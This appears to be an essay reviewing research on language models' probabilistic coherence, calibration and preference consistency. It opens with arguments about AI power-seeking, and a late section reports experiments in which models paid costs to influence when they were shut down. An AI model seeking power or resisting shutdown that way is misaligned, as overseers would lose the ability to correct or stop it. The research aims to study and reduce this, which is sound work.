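Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek power because it helps with a wide range of goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in this for agents that maximise expected utility. Tarsney assumes that AI agents will do so, and doubts that the argument from exploitation can establish it. The paper measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. An agent that gains options without losing any can do at least as well as before, whatever it wants, so an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the larger range. But most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which ones such agents will tend to choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might be able either to rule out any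 one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or to raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If it likes every outcome but one, it will rule out the bad one, but if it likes only one, it will raise the probability of that one. Power-seeking is easier to predict when a system has a good chance of near-total control, since being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Even then, a coherent agent might avoid power because it dislikes having it or because the attempt would require giving up too much.

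## Language models' beliefs under test

A competent system must have usable information about whatever its tasks test, but the probabilities it states may not match that information or be consistent with each other. Language models are easy to check for this because anyone can ask them for probabilities. They first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and developers then train them further to be useful.

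### Fifteen models and a bettor

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns on 100 "stock-days" (one stock on one date). Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and gave probabilities for the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session with no memory of the other answers. They then used a linear program to find the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked.

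In the case described earlier, which was unusually incoherent, a model's probability for a wide range of returns exceeded the sum of its probabilities for the two halves. The bettor buys one-dollar tickets on the two halves and sells one on the wide range. With returns measured in standard deviations, its gains and losses in cents are:

| | Between −1 and 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
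| Lower range, bought for 40 | +60 | −40 | −40 |
| Upper range, bought for 38.33 | −38.33 | +61.67 | −38.33 |
| Wide range, sold for 81.67 | −18.33 | −18.33 | +81.67 |
| Total | +3.34 | +3.34 | +3.34 |

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least a tenth of a cent, about twenty times what rounding could produce, on 48 of the 100 stock-days. The other models were GPT-OSS-20B; GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra; Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5; Gemini 3.5 Flash; Llama-4 Maverick; Qwen3-235B-A22B; and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

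Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. TabPFN, by contrast, was more accurate than its rival but much less coherent. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could affect their accuracy scores.

### Linked questions and stray remarks

Adding questions about how two stocks would move together made the forecasts less coherent and raised the bettor's profit by about a quarter of a cent per dollar. Extra questions can't reduce a bettor's profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly logic connected the answers. The tightly connected sets allowed 0.1 cents more profit when the questions linked two stocks, and 0.2 cents more when they linked two days.

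The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less coherent when the prompt included a note saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70 percent. Incoherence rose most, by up to about tenfold, when the note said that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even if a user's hunch is weak evidence about the stock, it should change the probabilities of related events together. Adding a news headline about the company also increased incoherence, although the headline was useful information. Adding a count of how often past returns had landed in each range reduced it.

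When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in a single prompt, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared.

### One conversation or many

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal compared separate conversations with single ones directly. They adapted questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about real events, and put them to Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. In separate conversations, Gemini gave these answers:

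| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | 75% or more? | 80% |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will its death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

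Each row illustrates one kind of error: probabilities that don't add up to 1, a higher probability for a more demanding claim, and different probabilities for the same claim in different words. Filbry and colleagues wrote ten scenarios for each kind. When a model gave its probabilities in separate conversations, a bettor could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and error. Within one conversation, the overall rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini, to one scenario in 30 for Gemma, and markedly for Qwen.

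The test counts any violation, however small, so it doesn't measure how severe the incoherence was. At least one pair of questions was also not quite equivalent, since a court can temporarily "block" a rule without "striking it down".

A language model can be coherent within a conversation more easily than it can hold a stable opinion. If it has just given a Democrat a 50 percent chance of winning, it only has to subtract to get the chance that another candidate wins. If asked about the other candidates first, it might give them 55 percent and then give the Democrat 45. Both conversations would be coherent, but the model's estimate for the Democrat would depend on which question came first.

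### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues also tested conditionalisation, using two games. In 20 Questions, a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. They compared the model's probabilities for the animals with those implied by its own estimates of how likely each reply would be. In ProteinWorld, a model has to identify an invented protein from measurements in an imaginary laboratory. The prompt specifies all the probabilities needed, so there is one correct answer.

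When they answered without written reasoning, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B-it, Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B all updated badly. By the end of both games, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a player that conditionalised exactly.

In one example, four proteins were equally likely before a measurement. The result had a relative likelihood of 0.354 if the protein was "Xylocorein", 0.012 if it was "Nebulase", and almost zero for the other two. The correct probability of Xylocorein after the measurement was therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967. Gemma-4-31B-it answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. The three newer models (the two Gemmas and Qwen-3.6) could use reasoning, and with it were almost exact on problems of this kind. In 20 Questions, reasoning narrowed the gap, and Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly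 consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, no simple formula gives the answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified simulation as the right method, but without a way to run code it made up the results. In one case it gave a probability of 85 percent for a protein when the correct answer was 26 percent. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and answered 27 percent.

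ProteinWorld shows that a model can calculate an update when the prompt supplies every number. A model could do this perfectly and still fail to revise its own forecasts about elections in the same way. 20 Questions is a better test of how a model revises its own beliefs because the comparison uses the model's own estimates.

### What counts as one agent

When two conversations with a language model give conflicting answers to much the same question, no difference in experience could justify the disagreement, because both run the same trained network. This is true even if the conversations don't count as one agent because neither has access to the other's answers. Nobody calls the trust or the timber company irrational when a bookmaker profits from their disagreement, but a difference in experience could justify theirs.

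In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein distinguishes the "agent of the model", which would be the same in every conversation, from the "agent of the context", which exists only within one. The experiments support the second idea much more than the first. Andrews suggests testing a model for coherence only while it plays a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

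If the case for coherence is that incoherence leads to losses, we also have to ask who bears them. Suppose a company lets a model set prices in thousands of separate chats. A customer could buy a fire ticket in one chat and sell it for more in another, and the company would lose money, so it has a reason to want the chats to agree, whether or not they form one agent. Each chat would have a reason to coordinate if they all cared about the company's money, but not if each were an agent that cared only about its own profits, because another chat's bad trade wouldn't reduce its profits. How far the norm applies across chats therefore depends on what they have in common, including their goals.

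Next-token training doesn't require a model to give a claim the same probability when the question's style changes. Dragonevskiy imagines training text by two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Each usually writes in a distinctive style. If a question's style points to the first author with 70 percent probability, the best prediction is a 70 percent chance that the answer will be yes. In the other style, the best prediction is 30 percent. If the model trades at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 30 cents in one style and sell it for 70 cents in the other, making 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data won't remove the gap, because both answers are correct predictions of the text. They become a problem only when the person asking chooses the style freely, so that it no longer indicates which author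 is writing.

Dragonevskiy also trained small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, against an opponent that looked for such bets. The training greatly reduced the models' incoherence about claims and their negations, but in half of the runs the models settled on uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for miscalibration prevented this. But at the largest size, near-perfect coherence came with near-maximal confidence on most questions, so part of the improvement was probably not real.

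### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues that a system that chooses its answers by predicting text can't avoid incoherence across conversations. Suppose a model is unsure which of three forecasts is right about when the summer's first fire will start:

| | June | July | June or July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast with weight 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast with weight 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
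| Forecast with weight 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

If the model always gives the most likely answer, it will give 30 percent for June and 40 percent for July. But it will also give 30 percent for "June or July", because the two less likely forecasts agree on that number and together are more likely than the other forecast. If it bets on these answers, it will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 on June and $40 for the same ticket on July, sell a "June or July" ticket for $30, and lose $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would report the averages of the forecasts, which are coherent. If the model instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it can even give different answers to the same question.

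Goldstein constructs circular preferences in the same way. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A. Asked about one pair at a time, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, because the rankings that support each choice have a total weight of 0.6. Bales's company board reached its circular preferences similarly, by majority vote.

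The argument assumes that the model's internal probabilities are consistent across related questions and spread out enough that no single forecast has half the weight. Goldstein expects training to ensure both, because models learn from text by many people who disagree.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B suggest that the second assumption often fails. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, with random sampling, and for 95 percent of the questions all five answers were identical. If no answer had more than half of the probability, five identical answers would occur at most about 6 percent of the time. So one number usually had most of the probability, but the model's forecasts were still incoherent. Averaging the five answers reduced the incoherence only a little. The incoherence seems to arise mainly because the model's usual answers to related questions don't fit together, which is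 a different fault from the one Goldstein describes.

It also seems possible for a system that predicts text to avoid the fault Goldstein describes. A model could write out the weighted average before it answers, and then be almost certain which number comes next. Goldstein replies that training discourages extreme predictions, but next-token training penalises confidence only when it is misplaced, so a model can be nearly certain that "4" follows "2 + 2 =". The hundredfold differences between models in Andrews and Sarkar's test also show that we can infer very little about how incoherent a system will be from the fact that it is a next-token predictor.

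Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents a language model from being coherent within a conversation, and the experiments support this. Such coherence could undermine his suggestion that people use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI system because, as he notes, a system that can see its earlier choices in the same conversation could avoid being pumped.

Some researchers look for a model's beliefs inside the network, where they might be coherent even if its answers aren't. Goldstein replies that such states would not be beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce coherent actions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contained well-calibrated information about whether their answers were right, but their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Stated confidence became more accurate when the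 researchers adjusted it to match this internal signal. A model can therefore have good internal information even when its stated probabilities are bad, though this doesn't show that the information is a belief.

### Why next-token training rewards calibration

Next-token training never compares a model's answers in separate conversations, but it does score every prediction against real text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a model puts a share q = 0.8 of its probability on a group of continuations that actually occur with frequency p = 0.6. If we multiply the probabilities of that group by s, and rescale everything to add up to 1, the average penalty changes by

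−p ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)q).

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is q − p = 0.2, so making s slightly smaller lowers the penalty. This slope is zero only when q equals p. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why a model that can make such simple adjustments should end up roughly calibrated.

This is calibration about text, not about the world. If most writers repeat a myth, a well-calibrated model will predict the myth. A calibrated model will also produce falsehoods when it has to write about facts it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

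The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training and less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that models with only next-token training were also calibrated about the meaning of their answers, not just the exact words. This held even for models with under a billion parameters.

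### How later training changes calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also compared three versions of one model. Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had only next-token training, and a second version that was also trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs, was badly miscalibrated. The difference fits the theory, because training a model to imitate text uses a proper scoring rule and this kind of preference training doesn't.

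Reinforcement learning can go wrong in a similar way. Developers often use a second model to score answers, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that these scoring models tend to give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct.

Even accurate grading can encourage overconfidence. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90 percent, a mistake loses nine points. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so the model should answer "I don't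 know", which scores zero.

Another remedy is to reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence q. The reward was

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

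Some proper scoring rules would fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but the model could score zero by giving an answer it knew was wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues show that bounded scoring rules can avoid this problem.

They tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, and on six other datasets:

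| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered the error on HotpotQA, probably because more of the model's confident answers were right. On the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the error grew. The combined reward greatly reduced the error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also helped on unfamiliar questions.

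*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists more than a dozen methods that add a proper scoring rule to the reward. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training for calibration cut the error from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly.

Training a language model to forecast accurately can also make its forecasts more coherent. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to reward forecasts that matched actual outcomes. The trained model's forecasts offered fewer opportunities for guaranteed profit, even though the reward did not measure consistency.

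### Measurements from 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The models were GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5 Mini and Nano, Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Flash-Lite. The results don't tell us how later models, such as the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models in Andrews and Sarkar's test, would do.

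Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 percent confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several of the other models. GPT-5 scored better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low.

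These scores measure more than calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, it would have been calibrated overall and scored 0.143. It did better because its confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A quarter of the questions were about facts the models had no way to look up, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually stated 25 percent confidence on these, as if guessing blindly, but they picked the right option more than 25 percent of the time.

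## Language models' preferences under test

Testers have no answer key for whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse, as they do for factual questions. Tests of preferences therefore check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and had them choose one by answering "A" or "B". The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, and open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. Each model answered each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, which gave a probability of choosing each one.

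To turn these probabilities into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If less poverty has a mean utility of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose less poverty 84 percent of the time. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, then uses them to predict choices between pairs it hasn't seen.

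These predictions were more accurate for larger models, whose preferences also formed fewer circles. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1 percent. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

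The outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so many triples are probably easy to rank. Close comparisons are harder, and in these some models favoured one letter regardless of which outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. They count it as a 50–50 choice, which made the fitted utilities predict other choices better.

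An agent with a preferential gap could have the same habit. Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an exactly indifferent agent also satisfies completeness. To tell indifference from a gap, researchers would need to use Thornley's test of slightly improving one option and seeing whether the agent then prefers it.

### Improving an option in seven steps

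Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a similar test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements from the same list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, ranging, for example, from a poor generator to an excellent one. After checks by people and by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. Each model then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the ladder's option over one unrelated statement as the option improved.

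If a model's preferences are coherent, a curve should never fall. Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether each curve had a statistically clear upward trend. For the six models they tested both with and without written reasoning, the shares of curves were:

| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear rise, no reasoning | Clear rise, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
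| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Even the best model failed on a fifth of its curves. Larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller and has no reasoning mode, scored 60.0 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to imitate larger ones makes the small models more coherent, but they didn't test this.

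When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so the failures don't come from an inability to identify the better version. Their choices contradicted the order of the versions only when they compared each version with something else.

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall for five of the six models, but a flat curve also never falls, so a model that always rejected the ladder's option would score 100 percent. Reasoning also lowered the share of clearly rising curves for all six models, so part of its apparent benefit may come from flatter curves. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the flattest curves. A flat curve can be coherent, because someone may reasonably prefer a cure for a disease to any generator, however good. But the test is easy to pass when no improvement would change the choice.

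A falling curve doesn't require a circle either. If a model chooses the generator over a horse 90 percent of the time, but a better generator over the horse only 80 percent of the time, its curve falls even though it prefers both generators to the horse. So a model could have almost no circles on Mazeika and colleagues' test and still have many falling curves.

The models did worst on personal freedom and religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because people disagree about these subjects in the text the models learned from. That may be right, but the evidence is limited because only three ladders concerned personal freedom and one concerned religion.

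### Why fitting is easier than predicting

Any record of strict choices between pairs of outcomes fits some utility function, as long as the choices never form a cycle. A good fit therefore shows little about what the agent will choose next. Mazeika and colleagues ran a harder test by predicting choices for pairs they had left out of the fitting, but the outcomes in those pairs already had utilities fitted from other choices. The fitted utilities can't predict choices about an outcome that was not included in the fitting.

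Suppose we have fitted utilities to your choices among the Fabergé egg, the wedding album and a ring. To predict your choice after someone adds a dollar to the egg, we also need to know that you like money. We get this kind of assumption from the order of the versions on a ladder, just as Afriat's theorem assumes that more tea is better.

Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 80 percent of each ladder's comparisons and used it to predict the rest. When they compared a trial in which the language model chose the ladder's option with one in which it didn't, the statistical model gave the first a higher probability about 92 percent of the time. That fell to 66 percent when they shuffled the order of the versions. For GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained only to predict the next token, a version's place on the ladder helped predict choices on 99 percent of the ladders, but only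 10.1 percent of the model's curves never fell. So we can predict roughly what this model will choose, but not that it will keep choosing an option after a small improvement.

### Attitudes to risk

*Sparks of Rationality* used questionnaires to test language models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Here too, models across several families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they could reason before answering.

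The researchers then measured one reasoning model's attitudes to risk by offering Qwen3-4B choices between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. It switched between the two almost exactly where their expected payoffs were equal. For a 10 percent chance of $100, that point is a sure $10. Its fitted utility was nearly proportional to money, and it gave losses little more weight than gains.

The axioms allow this attitude but don't require it, since they also permit risk aversion over money. Qwen3-4B may simply have calculated the expected values, as in a textbook exercise.

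The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to a bet with the same prize and unknown odds. This preference alone doesn't violate expected utility theory. The model might assign the unknown bet less than a 50 percent chance of winning, or it might rate the bets equally and always break the tie in favor of the known odds. To rule out these explanations, a tester would need to give the model linked choices like Ellsberg's and check that it still prefers the known odds when they are slightly worse.

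Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found aversion to ordinary risk in all twelve models they tested. These were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, two Gemma models, two Llama 3.1 models, two Qwen3 models and Ministral 3 8B. Each model chose between investment portfolios and had to answer at once with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

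V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent. A larger β means more aversion to risk.

| Portfolio | Utility for Qwen3 8B (β = 0.0031) | Utility for Ministral 3 8B (β = 0.0114) |
|---|---|---|
| Return 10%, standard deviation 30% | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Return 5%, standard deviation 10% | 4.6 | 3.6 |

So Qwen3 8B should choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one. An investor who delegates the choice without stating an attitude to risk gets a portfolio that reflects the model's attitude instead.

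The contrast with Qwen3-4B could come from the model, the lack of reasoning or the subject of the question. A model may draw on the cautious advice people usually give about savings when asked about an "annual financial portfolio", but do arithmetic when asked about a single gamble.

The models Buchanan and Foster tested never favoured a portfolio with both a lower return and more risk than the alternative. They also ranked portfolios consistently in at least 95 percent of the triples tested, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86 percent. But when offered the same portfolio twice under different letters, most models strongly favoured one letter. This bias costs an investor nothing when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a choice between two that are nearly as good as each other. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly the models preferred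 one of the original two.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Close comparisons are common in ethics. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Seven principles make 21 pairs. Each model judged every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets across the five models. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the first token, so the models could not reason before answering.

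They compared each set with three standards:

- **A single ranking.** The model gives at least a 50 percent probability to the answer that the ranking implies, for every pair. This held for 36 of the 60 sets.
- **A strict single ranking.** The probability is at least 90 percent for every pair. This held for 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model behaves as if it drew a ranking at random each time and answered accordingly. This held for 13 sets.

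If coin tosses decided each set of 21 answers, only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking, because 5,040 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns do. The models' choices therefore had a good deal of structure, though their preferences were usually weak.

Goldstein argues that language models have circular preferences because they predict text by many people with different rankings. The result for mixtures implies that a model that worked this way could fail the first standard but would always pass the third. Most sets failed the third, so drawing from a fixed mixture of rankings doesn't explain most of these choices.

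Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level, even though the wrongs themselves stayed the same. In one of Grok's sets, causing physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad. People's moral judgements also shift with order.

Averaging the answers hides this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's separate sets. A small invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking:

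| Probability of calling the first wrong worse | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or unfairness | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Unfairness or disloyalty | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Injury or disloyalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

In the first order, injury is worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than injury. Reversing the order reverses this cycle. Yet averaging the two orders ranks injury worst, then unfairness, then disloyalty. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, so their method could make a model look more coherent than it is in any one conversation. However, their averages did predict other choices, which suggests that averaging also removes noise.

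### What training can install

Developers can change these preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the probabilities implied by a chosen utility function. They set β to 0.0001 for one copy, making it almost risk-neutral, and to 0.0045 for a second. On portfolios not seen in training, the fitted values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies also became almost indifferent between identical portfolios labelled with different letters. The added portfolio disturbed the first copy slightly less than it did the original model, but it disturbed the second copy more.

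Mazeika and colleagues trained a wider set of preferences into a model. For each question, they had a larger Llama model play six citizens with profiles from US census data and recorded their votes. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the same answers. On new questions, its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. But the share of its free-form answers that named its own highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 percent. The training changed the model's answers to "A or B" questions without making them a better guide to what it would choose in its own words.

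A developer could also train a model for consistency without choosing its preferences. Andrews has proposed penalizing choices that fail Afriat's test. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) instead trained Chronos-2, a model that forecasts series of numbers, on 50,000 simulated shoppers whose purchases all pass the test. They then tested it on the choices of 154 real people, only 20 of whom were fully consistent. The training reduced its errors by 31 percent for the next choice and by 17 to 18 percent over longer periods, so consistent examples helped the model predict people who are only roughly consistent. But this model predicts other people's choices, so the result doesn't show that such training would make a language model's own choices coherent.

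### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley and several co-authors want to install preferential gaps instead of removing them, so that an agent pursues its goals well but doesn't resist shutdown. They propose that an agent should have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It would prefer collecting four coins before a noon shutdown to collecting three before a noon shutdown, but it would have no preference between any run that ends at noon and any run that ends at one. An extra coin in the longer run wouldn't change this. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that, given some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another.

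Ordinary training would tend to remove this gap, because a longer run usually offers more reward. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a reward that shrinks when an agent repeats the same length. Suppose an agent receives 1 for doing as well as possible in a run of either length, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier run of the same length. Over ten runs, an agent that always chooses the longer run receives about 6.5, while one that chooses by coin toss averages about 8.0. The best policy is to choose the length at random and then do the task well. Simple agents learned to do both in gridworlds, which are small artificial environments where an agent moves from square to square.

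Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In test environments, their agents pursued goals 11 or 18 percent more effectively than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The language models, a Qwen model and a Llama model, scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and random choice of length.

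The researchers also put the language models in a new kind of situation, in which they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

After training, a model almost never pays if it always gives its most likely answer, but it still pays in about a quarter of cases if it samples its answers, as chatbots usually do. Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that never pays, so these models have only part of the property it requires. They may still pay because training a model to choose randomly between lengths also makes its other choices more random.

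### Preferences, prompts or a role

Some of the preferences these tests measure don't depend on how a prompt is worded. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, relabelled the options, added typing errors and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. This is compatible with the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found, because a model can rank a cured child far above a kayak in every language and still be swayed by position when it values two options about equally.

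A utility function that stays the same when the questions are translated may still belong to a role the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues asked a Llama model to answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. The same network can therefore produce very different preferences on request. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B stopped gambling almost entirely, however good the odds, when it was told to act as if it felt fear. The ordinary "helpful assistant" may be another role that training has made the default.

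Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could read an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. That counts against the idea that the model makes up each answer separately. But a model that only predicts what an assistant would say also needs some internal record of what the assistant likes.

A stable role may be enough for someone who hands decisions to a model. The trust doesn't need to know whether its purchasing system really wants trees, as long as the system chooses as if it did, including in free-form decisions with real consequences. Few of the tests include such decisions. Most use imaginary outcomes, so a model loses nothing by giving circular answers.

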